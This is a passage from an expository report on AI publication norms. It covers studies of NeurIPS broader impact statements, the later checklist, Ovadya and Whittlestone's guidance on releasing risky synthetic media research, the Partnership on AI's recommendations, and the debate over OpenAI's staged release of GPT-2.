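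The team counted every statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones individually to see how many authors had opted out. They classified 185 papers, or 10 per cent, as opting out, including 45 of 74 that they found ambiguous. The rate was 25 per cent for theory papers and 2 per cent for applications papers. Three-quarters of the theorists therefore attempted a statement, although the rules made it easy for many of them to opt out.

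Ashurst and colleagues also counted 403 uses of "privacy" in the statements, 641 of "bias" or "biases", 243 of "fairness", 113 of "malicious" and 79 of "surveillance". Neither "deepfakes" nor "misinformation" was among the common terms they listed. The statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative". The researchers called this a crude measure. An author who mentions a medical use, for example, may mean it as a benefit without using any positive word.

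Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a smaller number more closely. They put the papers in random order and sorted passages into themes, which they revised as they went along. They stopped after 300 statements because further ones added little that was new. Then they went back and counted how many of the 300 mentioned each theme:

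| Theme | Statements | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Efficiency | 90 | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 72 | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 | 21.3% |
| Privacy, including surveillance | 58 | 19.3% |
| Environment | 30 | 10% |
| Employment | 19 | 6.3% |
| Media, mainly misinformation | 18 | 6% |

Bias was thus four times as common a subject as media. Deepfakes were a specialised concern among people writing the statements in 2020, but the 6 per cent figure is not evidence that authors neglected synthetic media, because most NeurIPS papers have nothing to do with generating pictures, voices or text. If the sample is representative, roughly 115 accepted papers discussed effects on the media, and some of those described ways to detect harmful content.

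Many statements mentioned no social consequences. Some authors listed only technical benefits, such as faster training, and others added a short warning at the end. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 72 of the 300 statements named someone who should act to reduce a harm, such as companies, policymakers or other researchers. Another 22 made a recommendation without saying who should act on it.

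The third study, *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020), surveyed researchers about their experience with the statements. The anonymous online survey was circulated through email lists, chat groups and social media, and received 50 replies. About three-quarters of the respondents had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. Of these, 84 per cent had written the statement without help from anyone but their co-authors, and most had spent less than two hours on it. More than 75 per cent believed that reviewers had ignored the statements, and almost 90 per cent found it unclear how they would be assessed. The sample is small and self-selected, so these percentages are only a rough guide to opinion at the conference.

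### What authors of generative models wrote about misuse

Some authors whose methods could produce synthetic media warned openly about misuse. Nanayakkara and colleagues quoted Hong and colleagues, who had developed a type of image generator called spatially stochastic networks. Hong's team hoped that easier tools would let a wider range of people create content, but warned that the same ease would lower the "technical entry barrier" for abusers and that someone could use their method to make harmful deepfakes. They also raised the possible need for regulation. Scialom and colleagues, who worked on text generation, warned that malicious actors could use the technology for misleading news, impersonation and deceit.

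Others acknowledged a risk but pointed out that it already existed. Phuoc and colleagues wrote that their method could help people manipulate images for misinformation, "similar to existing image editing software". Biggs and colleagues made this argument more generally, calling their method an improvement on existing capabilities and therefore unlikely to make misuse easier. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it released the full GPT-2, and in both cases small improvements can add up.

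The authors mostly proposed remedies that others would have to carry out, such as better detection of misuse and laws or policies for deepfakes. In their discussion of media, Nanayakkara and colleagues reported worries about fake news and misinformation but described no author who discussed sexual images made without consent, although people had been making them since 2017.

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had by far the most thorough statement. Ashurst and colleagues noted that it discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and that some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing these issues. Few research groups had the resources for that. Excluding the GPT-3 paper, statements on language processing still averaged 223 words, compared with 166 in computer vision. The difference may reflect the year of argument over GPT-2, but it may also reflect the many subjects in computer vision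 that are unrelated to faking pictures.

### Objections and replies

Many researchers objected that they could not predict how others would use their work. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one of them told Abuhamad and Rheault. Hecht and colleagues had anticipated this complaint, arguing that papers and grant proposals already made predictions, though only favourable ones, and that many harms were easy to foresee. People had known for years, for instance, that self-driving vehicles could put drivers out of work.

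This reply justifies asking for both sides but does not show that researchers are good at the task. Prunkl and colleagues described an experiment in Britain in which nanoscience researchers applying for grants had to list possible harms. Most named minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, some said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Synthetic media may be an easier case, since the *Synthesizing Obama* researchers had thought about abuse in 2017 without any conference asking them to.

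A related objection was that a short statement would make serious questions look simple. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto said the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues", and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors write impact statements instead. Raji replied that researchers who left such questions entirely to ethics specialists misunderstood their own responsibility. Prunkl and colleagues thought researchers were well placed to identify technical limitations and likely applications, but that judging the social consequences also required other expertise. They compared the requirement to asking ethicists whether a computer could feasibly carry out a method.

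The statements also invited boilerplate. One survey respondent expected them to become "pro forma with time", because authors could borrow from previous years. Hecht and colleagues had discouraged stock phrases but argued that even these were better than saying nothing. The evidence from 2020 gives this argument only limited support. Some authors copied NeurIPS's suggested sentence that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society, which told readers almost nothing. NeurIPS required the section but set no quality standard, and Ashurst and colleagues concluded that the process encouraged minimal effort.

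Respondents who complained of a burden on "already overworked researchers" had a weaker case, at least that year. Most surveyed authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and it did not count toward the eight-page limit. A more demanding requirement would have produced better statements but also strengthened this complaint.

The requirement had almost no effect on what the conference published. Hecht and colleagues had wanted reviewers to reject papers that misrepresented their impact, but NeurIPS ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, and its ethics review led to only four rejections. The requirement could also do little to slow the spread of dangerous methods, because NeurIPS allowed authors to post their papers publicly before and during review, and a rejected author could publish the same work elsewhere.

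### Whether research changed

Prunkl and colleagues had suggested that the requirement might help people anticipate harms, act against them, reflect on their own work, or coordinate with others. Ashurst and colleagues found evidence of reflection and coordination. Most authors had engaged with the task to some degree, and the statements showed which risks the field widely recognised. Ashurst and colleagues did not report evidence that the requirement had led authors to abandon or redirect projects.

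Nanayakkara and colleagues wrote that it was too early to know whether the exercise had changed anyone's research. NeurIPS had announced the rule when much of the work was well advanced, and most statements appeared to describe finished projects in retrospect. Nanayakkara's team suggested interviewing researchers and checking whether the concerns in one year's statements influenced the next year's papers. The clearest direct effects in 2020 were on conditionally accepted papers, where some researchers had to change their data or rewrite their statements. Those changes came from the ethics review, and the statement requirement alone had no comparable mechanism for bringing them about.

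### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist after one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the programme chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The chairs had consulted the survey of 2020 authors, the workshop on broader impacts and researchers in other communities. They also wanted authors to consider these questions while writing, so they put the checklist in the paper template.

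The checklist covered reproducibility, limitations and research ethics as well as social harm. Authors had to say whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, and the checklist gave disinformation and surveillance as examples. They could answer "no" or "not applicable" with a short justification. The chairs assured them that "no" was sometimes acceptable and not a ground for rejection. Authors no longer had to write about benefits or keep the discussion in a separate section. The discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight to nine pages. As Ashurst and colleagues pointed out, authors could use the extra page for something else, and researchers would find it harder to track a discussion spread through the paper.

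The ethics review continued under the 2021 rules, with reviewers advising and only the programme chairs able to reject a paper on ethical grounds. According to NeurIPS, the chairs rejected one paper that year and accepted a small number on conditions. The conference added a code of ethics in 2023. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers had flagged 502 papers (3.77 per cent of submissions), compared with 474 (4.37 per cent) in 2022. These totals cannot be compared with the thirteen papers of 2020, which had already passed a test of technical quality.

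ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language processing conferences, based most of its checklist on the 2021 NeurIPS version. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's largest meetings, instead required a separate impact statement in 2024. It supplied a stock sentence that authors could copy if they saw no consequence that needed particular discussion.

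## Written guidance on publishing risky research

The NeurIPS rule made authors describe possible harms but gave no guidance on what to do with a method that looked dangerous. Other people had been writing advice on that since 2019. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), the advice most directly about synthetic media, came out in July of that year, between the second and third releases of GPT-2. Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted to give researchers a shared vocabulary and a set of options rather than argue for a particular rule, because they feared that the debate would be reduced to "open" against "closed".

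Aviv Ovadya, the technologist who had predicted that makers of fakes would get around detectors, wrote this paper with Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. They pointed out that people had already used face swaps to harass journalists and imitation voices to steal money, and that a spy had allegedly used a generated face to approach targets. The paper was mainly about deepfakes and similar synthetic media, which had been a comparison in OpenAI's announcement and a minor example in the proposal behind the NeurIPS statements.

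### How research leads to harm

Ovadya and Whittlestone described three kinds of hazard, each helpful to a different sort of abuser. A product hazard is finished software that people can misuse without any skill. A data hazard is material, such as source code or a trained model, that helps people who can program but have no research team. An attention hazard is an idea, such as using a cloned voice to make a phone scam more convincing.

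The remedies can conflict. Researchers can avoid drawing attention to a misuse (an "attention hazard") by keeping quiet about it, but telephone companies may do nothing about faked caller numbers until the public is worried. OpenAI had faced this conflict in February 2019, when its warnings about GPT-2 started a debate about publication and were followed by internet forum discussions of misuse.

A hazard does not always turn into harm. Abusers have to learn of a capability and believe it would help them. Whether they can then use it depends on the staff they can hire, how easily they can reproduce or modify the system, and whether it fits into what they already do. Finally, they have to benefit enough to continue. Ovadya and Whittlestone therefore thought the absence of misuse so far was a poor argument for a technique's safety, since the technique might be one step from misuse or many. Face2Face,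 the live facial puppetry system, had existed for three years without being made into an easy-to-use product, which they thought made harmful use vastly less likely. Its makers had kept their code private, although abusers may also have needed it less because free face-swapping programs were available.

They called movement along this path an "access ratchet" because people rarely lose access to a technology once they have it. A developer can therefore start with a cautious release and loosen it later, but not the reverse.

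### The release options, applied to a cloned voice

Ovadya and Whittlestone sorted the choices under three headings:

- **Content:** a working system, source code, training data, a trained model, or only a paper, each in fuller or weaker versions.
- **Timing:** at once, on a set date, in stages, after some outside event such as a replication, or after a review repeated at intervals.
- **Distribution:** to everyone, to people who apply, to people or organisations with a safety clearance, or within a trusted group of researchers.

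The guidance adds four safeguards for systems that can impersonate people. Developers can require the consent of the person imitated, avoid making fakes harder to detect, watermark the output, or keep a central record of everything the system changes.

Suppose a university group has built a model that copies a voice from a short recording. It has a paper, the code, the trained weights and a web page where visitors can try the model. Ovadya and Whittlestone used voice cloning to illustrate the path to harm but did not draw up a release plan for it. The group might begin by noticing that telephone fraudsters already have scripts and callers, so a cloned voice would fit easily into their work, and that in the United States they could also fake a relative's number. Misuse is therefore likely once the tool is easy to use. One plan that the options allow is this:

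| Component | Who could misuse it | Possible release | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Anyone with a browser | At once, but users must read set phrases aloud to show that the voice is theirs, and the output carries a watermark | Users may defeat the check or remove the watermark |
| Paper | Skilled engineers | At once, without some details of the training | Other groups may work out the details |
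| Code | Programmers with data and computers | After six months, with early notice to telephone companies and makers of detectors | Nobody may use the time to build defences |
| Weights | Programmers who could not train the model | To approved researchers, with a review every two months and wider release if someone publishes an equivalent | One leak ends the restriction |

The check on the demonstration copies one used by Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company. Lyrebird made its users speak particular phrases so that they could not upload a recording of somebody else.

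The plan has a drawback even if it works, because other scientists cannot fully check the group's results. It could also fail through no fault of the group. Ovadya and Whittlestone named several such difficulties. In the composition problem, someone combines the incomplete paper with another team's harmless-looking code. In the defector problem, a rival ignores the restraint and publishes. In the slow drip problem, research advances in steps so small that no single paper seems too risky to publish. The conflation problem is the hardest to plan around, because sometimes the honest goal of the research is itself the dangerous capability. For example, a synthetic voice good enough to restore a patient's speech could also be used to deceive the patient's family.

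### Institutions and disagreements

A university group could not easily run such a plan alone. Ovadya and Whittlestone looked at how other fields share the work. Biologists assign microorganisms to risk levels, with laboratory rules for each. Computer security has centres that coordinate the disclosure of flaws. The boards that protect human research subjects scrutinise the riskiest studies most closely. Machine learning lacked equivalents, so they proposed funding experts to assess research at researchers' request and creating a shared system to vet people who wanted access to sensitive models. Without such a system, laboratories were checking applicants themselves, often by searching their names on Google. Ovadya and Whittlestone argued that good procedures might make research more open, since laboratories were already withholding results on their own judgement.

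They expected disagreement. Some researchers value openness in itself. Others accept restrictions in principle but fear concentrating power in a few laboratories, or causing panic, more than they fear misuse. People also disagree about whether a delay achieves anything when others can rebuild the technology. Another dispute is whether publication helps defenders more than attackers, which Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe later analysed. Finally, people disagree about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive, and those who expect them soon have a reason to practise restraint early, even with a nearly harmless model. This last disagreement explains much of the argument over GPT-2, which OpenAI had treated partly as a rehearsal.

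That October, Whittlestone and Ovadya published a shorter paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019). They wrote that any publication norm must specify what the release options are, when to use each, how to decide, who takes part, and who manages and pays for it all. They also noted that few researchers or laboratories published a fully working system every time. Researchers were already choosing what to release, often for practical or commercial reasons.

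### The Partnership on AI takes up the question

The Partnership on AI had begun work a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2. In early March 2019, the two organizations hosted a dinner where guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough consisting of a paper, code, training data and a trained model. One of the invented breakthroughs was in video synthesis. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley write in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 inspired the event. The hosts concluded that refusing to publish might delay similar work by only a few months or years, so a panel should ask what defenders could do in that time.

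After the dinner, a survey of 20 researchers, which the hosts called unscientific, found no consensus. One group wanted openness in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. The respondents agreed that if the field restricted publication, it should have common rules. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* acknowledged that the field had none by the end of the year, but welcomed the discussion "against a backdrop of increasingly convincing deepfake videos".

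Ovadya and Whittlestone contributed to the Partnership on AI's project, and its draft list of release strategies used several of their terms. On its project page, the Partnership described another difficulty in adopting computer security's custom of warning defenders. A researcher with a new way of making fake video could warn people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to build detectors.

The Partnership consulted widely. In May 2020 it held two public meetings jointly with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, whose later recommendations included compulsory impact statements and extra pages in papers. It also ran a workshop at NeurIPS that year. The people it thanked for contributions or comments included staff of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook, DeepMind and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and several researchers who had proposed or studied the NeurIPS statements.

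### Six recommendations

The project ended in a white paper, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which came out in May 2021. Its recommendations were these:

1. Researchers should say in their papers what is new and why they did the work, what its use might lead to, and how much computing it took.
2. Researchers should make conversation about consequences a normal part of their work, for example by holding seminars on it.
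3. Research leaders should look for possible harms early, while a project can still change.
4. Research leaders should praise people who point out harms.
5. Conferences and journals should have reviewers judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences.
6. Conferences and journals should have a separate group of experts, from several disciplines, decide what to do about papers that pose serious risks.

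The request for computing figures was partly for security, because the figures indicate how much an abuser would have to spend to train a similar model.

The Partnership had good reason to keep the two kinds of review apart, because authors would be less frank about risks if frankness could get a paper rejected. Ordinary reviewers would therefore mark the quality of the risk discussion, and the experts would separately assess the danger. For a risky paper that was otherwise good enough to accept, the experts might suggest leaving out some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to approved people. The Partnership took these options from Ovadya and Whittlestone and wanted them used rarely.

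Synthetic media had become a smaller part of the subject by then. The white paper advises researchers publishing a video manipulation method that could produce non-consensual deepfakes to name its legitimate uses, such as film effects, and to mention detectors. But more of its cases concern chatbots that produce abuse or software that judges people from their faces.

The Partnership listed weaknesses in its own advice. Reviewers were already overworked, and a discussion of misuse could give criminals ideas. The Partnership had also suggested that researchers discuss the consequences of bigger advances at greater length, which might tempt them to understate their achievements.

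### Who adopted the advice

The Partnership's recommendations were not binding. It called them a first step and noted that they did not represent the views of any particular member.

It is unclear how many laboratories or journals adopted the recommendations. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, 2022) discusses the white paper alongside the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, but NeurIPS had announced the checklist in March, two months before the white paper appeared. Google had said publicly in 2019 that it reviewed research for potential abuse before releasing it, so its practice also predated the recommendations. Outsiders could not easily check what any company did because, as the Partnership on AI complained, companies rarely published details of their internal reviews.

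### The synthetic media framework of 2023

The Partnership's separate programme on synthetic media is better documented. In February 2023 the Partnership published *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (Partnership on AI, 2023), with advice for people who build the technology, make content with it or distribute that content. According to Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, ten organisations supported the framework from the start, including OpenAI, Adobe, TikTok, the BBC and the voice-cloning company Respeecher. Meta and Microsoft joined that June (Axios, *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on "synthetic media"*, 2023).

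Under the framework, builders, who include academics and open-source developers, should:

- tell users what a tool can do, where it fails and what risks it carries
- give creators and distributors ways to disclose that content is synthetic
- try to build hidden marks of origin into code, datasets, models and output
- support research on what data the field should share
- work on output that forensic tools can recognise and on marks that last
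- publish rules of use and try to enforce them

None of these items concerns whether or when to release a model. A developer could publish a model's weights immediately and still follow all of them, although people who downloaded the weights might be able to turn off the marking. The Partnership acknowledged that making marks durable was an unsolved research problem. The advice on consent applies to people who make or publish content. The framework focuses on pictures and sound, so a text generator like GPT-2 would fall outside its main scope.

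The Partnership does not audit or certify supporters, but each agreed to contribute a case example every year. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) analysed the first eleven, including one from the Partnership itself, in *From Principles to Practices*. They wrote that they could enforce the reporting but not the guidance. Adobe described attaching signed records of origin to images from its Firefly generator. Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, described blocking harmful content before a customer could produce it. The Canadian broadcaster CBC considered using AI to hide a source's identity but decided against it.

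These reports are fair evidence of what the supporters were doing but weak evidence that the framework was the cause. Each organisation chose its own subject and how much detail to give. Some of the work also began before the framework. Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times had started an initiative on records of origin in 2020, according to Leibowicz's *Regulating Reality* (2025). Leibowicz, who led the Partnership's work on media, also acknowledged complaints that the Partnership was too close to industry. Most of its partners have been civil society organisations, but *PAI annual report 2025* (Partnership on AI, 2026) shows that companies supplied 53 per cent of its revenue.

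Later reports dealt largely with labels. Meta told the Partnership on AI that its "Made with AI" label, introduced in May 2024, had been applied to pictures with only minor edits. The last round of cases, from Google and two civil society groups, came out in 2025. In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) drew on all 18 supporters to recommend labels that explain how content was made, consent even for the use of public material, and the removal of child sexual abuse material from training data. They made no recommendation on when to release a model.

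European Union law now requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The European Commission published a voluntary code in June 2026 to help companies show that they comply.

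## The view that the precedents helped

Most people who defended the caution of 2019 and 2020 expected machine learning researchers to face harder decisions about publication later, and thought the field should practise on an easy case. They did not think GPT-2 itself was very dangerous. They also argued that a laboratory that withholds a model can still release it later, and that when one laboratory holds back, it is easier for others to do the same.

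### Practising while mistakes are cheap

Two essays in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, set out the dispute soon after OpenAI's announcement. Hugh Zhang, an editor of the magazine and a researcher at Stanford University, urged OpenAI to publish the full model in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019).

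Zelikman did expect some harm, and worried most about astroturfing, which means faking popular support for a cause. Nearly identical wording had exposed a campaign of fake comments urging US regulators to end net neutrality, but a text generator could make every comment different. He conceded that a copy of GPT-2 would probably be online within months, and that the governments and large companies with most to gain from misuse could build their own. He wanted researchers to argue about release on "lower-consequence examples" such as GPT-2, which he called "a good toy example", so that they would have expectations and guidelines ready for worse ones. That argument did not depend on keeping the model from those governments and companies.

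Jack Clark of OpenAI made a similar argument to Congress on 13 June 2019. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), he said OpenAI was unsure how serious the threat was, how to gather evidence about it systematically, or how to weigh it against the model's usefulness to scientists. He said it chose caution partly to get researchers talking about when and how to publish, and partly to learn what new norms might look like by trying one approach itself. That August he told MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build artificial general intelligence would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because AI had none.

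Clark was speaking at a House Intelligence Committee hearing about deepfakes, transcribed in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). The chairman, Adam Schiff, opened with clips of a cloned voice and swapped faces, then warned about troll farms that could generate false news stories. Clark told the members that "science runs on openness" but that researchers had to consider other ways of releasing technology. Alarm about deepfakes gave OpenAI a chance to promote its policy in Congress, although deepfakes had not led to the policy, which was already four months old.

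The rehearsal argument also applies to the NeurIPS statements. The Partnership on AI described both the statements and the staged release as "recent pilots", and noted that biosecurity and computer security had had longer to develop such practices. People did learn from the pilots, and the drawbacks were small. The statements took most of the surveyed authors little time, and NeurIPS could revise the requirement after a year. OpenAI found that negotiating a separate agreement with every research partner was slow. Without the staged release, it could have learned this with a model that mattered more.

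Almost any failed experiment can be described as practice, so this argument is persuasive only if someone later uses the lessons and the easy case resembles the hard ones. GPT-2 came in four sizes, so it was natural to release the smallest first, but a laboratory with a single dangerous model would learn little from that approach. Zelikman also thought the exercise had to attract attention, so he preferred a flat refusal to a delay of a fixed number of months. He might have supported the delay if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications in that time. But a refusal that later looks unnecessary can make people less inclined to believe the next warning.

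### Published weights cannot be recalled

The law professor Rebecca Crootof gave the fullest outside defence that year, in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. Crootof (2019) wrote that a developer can always publish research later, but "once released, it cannot be reined in." People still make this argument about much more capable systems. In a discussion of *Staged release* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wanted people to demand staged release for any model claimed to match or surpass the current frontier, mainly because the developer then does not hand over the weights immediately.

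Zhang accepted part of this. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as deepfakes and Photoshop. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin's censors could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas thirty years of Photoshop had done society little damage. Zhang therefore thought publicity was a better defence than secrecy, though he allowed that a particularly dangerous deceptive technology might justify a short delay while the public learned about it. If OpenAI believed GPT-2 was such a case, he thought it should set a release date.

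Zelikman doubted that awareness would help as much with text. A reader who knows that any comment may be fake still has to decide which ones to believe. Websites could verify everyone's identity, but users would lose their anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trust, but that would strengthen echo chambers. They could also write at a length that machines could not yet manage, but few would do that for an online comment.

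Neither writer put numbers on the choice, but a simple inequality shows what they disagreed about. Withholding a model pays when

$$p \times H \times s > C$$

Here *p* is the probability that publication leads to serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm, *s* is the share of that harm that a delay can prevent, and *C* is the size of the delay's drawbacks. These include the loss of research and useful products that people would have produced in the meantime, and any extra power the delay gives the developer.

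The figures below are invented and are not estimates for GPT-2. The probability of harm is 10 per cent in every row. Harm and cost are in the same arbitrary units.

| Case | Harm | Share preventable | Expected harm prevented | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Nobody else has the model | 100 | 50% | 5 | 2 | Withhold |
| Others will soon publish a copy | 100 | 10% | 1 | 2 | Publish |
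| Many people need the model | 100 | 50% | 5 | 6 | Publish |
| Ten times the harm, copy coming soon | 1,000 | 10% | 10 | 2 | Withhold |
| Ten times the harm, copy already public | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 2 | Publish |

Halving any one of the first three quantities has the same effect, because they multiply, but the argument from irreversibility depends most on *s*. Waiting is useful only while it keeps the capability away from abusers, and other people can end that at any time by publishing a copy. A sufficiently dangerous model can justify a delay even when *s* is small, though not when it is zero, which is why this argument is stronger for frontier models than it was for GPT-2.

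The preventable share has two parts. Suppose misuse would cause harm at a steady rate for five years, until better defences arrive anyway, and another group publishes an equivalent model after six months. However long the first developer waits, it prevents only the first six months of harm, or 10 per cent. Now suppose defenders use those six months to build something that they would not otherwise have had, and it removes a fifth of the remaining harm. Then

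$$s = 0.10 + (0.90 \times 0.20) = 0.28$$

With the harm, probability and cost from the first row of the table, the expected harm prevented rises from 1 to 2.8, which exceeds the cost of 2. In this example, withholding is worthwhile only if defenders make good use of the time.

OpenAI knew that it had limited control over access to GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once the laboratory had described the model and published the smaller versions, because motivated people could rebuild the rest. Falling costs make long delays harder still. In 2024, Clark published a rough estimate that training a model like GPT-2 had cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 five years later. The delay can last longer when a model is expensive to copy. *Publication decisions for large language models* reports that openly published models similar to GPT-3 took more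 than two years to appear.

By waiting, a developer may learn how dangerous the model is, an advantage the inequality leaves out. Clark told Congress that staged release let OpenAI watch how people used each version and correct its assessment of the threat. Such learning is valuable if a bad result would change the decision. OpenAI had left itself room to change its plan, but it never said how much misuse would lead it to do so.

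Irreversibility does not always justify withholding research, because months of lost research cannot be recovered either. Nobody can foresee every misuse, so a developer who waits for certainty will never publish. Crootof warned that a strong precautionary rule could become a "paralyzing principle". She wanted researchers to weigh the benefits lost by withholding against the likelihood, size and permanence of the harm.

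### Making it easier for others to pause

In his testimony, Clark called staged release and research partnerships prototype "new norms" that OpenAI hoped to "evangelize" among researchers and policymakers. By October, Crootof was calling OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" and listing others who had acted with similar caution. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which built the fake-news generator Grover, held back its large version partly because of OpenAI's argument. Crootof also listed Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, although AI21 was keeping pace with others more than holding back, since it matched the size of models already public. Solaiman and colleagues added that Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had used a Partnership on AI steering committee to help design their Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build detectors.

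The best-documented case is that of Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich. In June 2019 he announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800, and Google had provided free computing time for the training. He also published a long essay defending his decision and invited readers to change his mind. Six days later he announced that he would keep the model private.

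Leahy gives his reasons in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post with the same title as his second essay. An hour-long conversation with Clark and two of GPT-2's developers improved his opinion of OpenAI, but he was persuaded only after a later talk with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. He changed his mind because he thought that one day "someone will create something truly dangerous", and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. He wrote that they should be able to postpone a release for further evaluation without fear of ridicule, even if their concerns later proved wrong.

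Leahy's decision is good evidence that OpenAI's example could influence someone who disagreed with its judgement of the model, but it doesn't show that the example prevented any harm. His copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had already released, and one commenter called his decision purely symbolic.

When several groups can each publish alone, the least cautious one effectively decides for everyone, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. If five groups have equivalent models and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If a respected laboratory's example raises each group's chance to 90 per cent, the chance that all five hold back rises to about 59 per cent. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves roughly two chances in five that somebody publishes.

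Clark came to suspect that there would have been fewer copies of GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because its caution provoked some researchers into trying to prove it wrong. His examples were Salesforce's CTRL, Grover, and OpenGPT-2, a replication by students at Brown University. Clark therefore saw Grover as a reaction against OpenAI's break with openness, while Crootof saw it as an imitation of OpenAI's caution. Both could be right, since Grover's makers built a comparable model and then restricted it for a time. Zhang feared instead that other laboratories would follow OpenAI and end the open culture that had benefited the field.

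Some observers thought GPT-2's staged release was more useful as an example than as a delay. Chip Huyen, a deep learning engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging had not been particularly useful for GPT-2 because others could replicate the model so easily. But she said it might help by setting "a precedent for future projects", since people would now see staged release as an option. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised OpenAI's attempt to design a gradual release but doubted that it deserved "all the fanfare".

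Her prediction has a mixed record. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), most developers for years preferred to add safeguards and then release their models. Then, in 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners. Miles Brundage was still defending the caution over GPT-2 in a dispute with OpenAI in 2025.

### What would have to be true

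Whittlestone and Ovadya traced most disagreement about openness to beliefs about the risks on each side, whether restriction works, and what the field will need in future. Defenders of the precedents were at least partly right about what the field would need. In 2019 they could only predict that much more dangerous models would come. By 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

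Their other assumptions are harder to check. Irreversibility justified the delay only if GPT-2 stayed scarce long enough for someone to build defences, and if those defences were worth more than the research that the delay held up. The example helped only if more people paused because of it than published because of it. A further assumption is that restriction did not give laboratories a respectable excuse for commercial secrecy. Crootof answered that a laboratory can describe what its model does and explain why it is withholding the model, so that outsiders can criticise weak reasons.

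The rehearsal argument depends the least on GPT-2 itself. The exercise could have been worthwhile even if the model was harmless and anyone could copy it, as long as developers later made better decisions because of what they learned in 2019.

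## The view that the precedents hindered openness and credibility

Critics thought that OpenAI did harm by withholding GPT-2, even as a rehearsal. They complained that this kept outsiders from checking the work or building on it, and that OpenAI had given journalists an alarming story. They also feared that a false alarm would weaken later warnings and that safety would become a respectable excuse for commercial secrecy. Nearly all of these criticisms were about the staged release, since neither the NeurIPS statements nor the written guidance stopped anyone from publishing code or weights.

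### Checking the work and building on it

Hugh Zhang's open letter in The Gradient argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on one another's code, and that openness also let them test extraordinary claims. Zhang wrote that nobody doubted OpenAI's results, but that the laboratory had earned this trust through its earlier open work, and other groups might lie. His letter also shows how hard it was to judge GPT-2 from outside. He had linked to the wrong page of sample texts, and after one of the model's developers told him so, he conceded that the unselected samples were much closer to the ones OpenAI had showcased than he had thought.

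According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society*, Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine learning research, said the restriction harmed students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the fewest resources. She said it did little to stop malicious groups from replicating the model.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the deep learning group fast.ai, put numbers on this the day after the announcement. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, started from the earlier GPT, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need ten such servers for a month. Each cost $7.34 an hour to rent:

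$$10 \times \$7.34 \times 24 \times 30 \approx \$53{,}000$$

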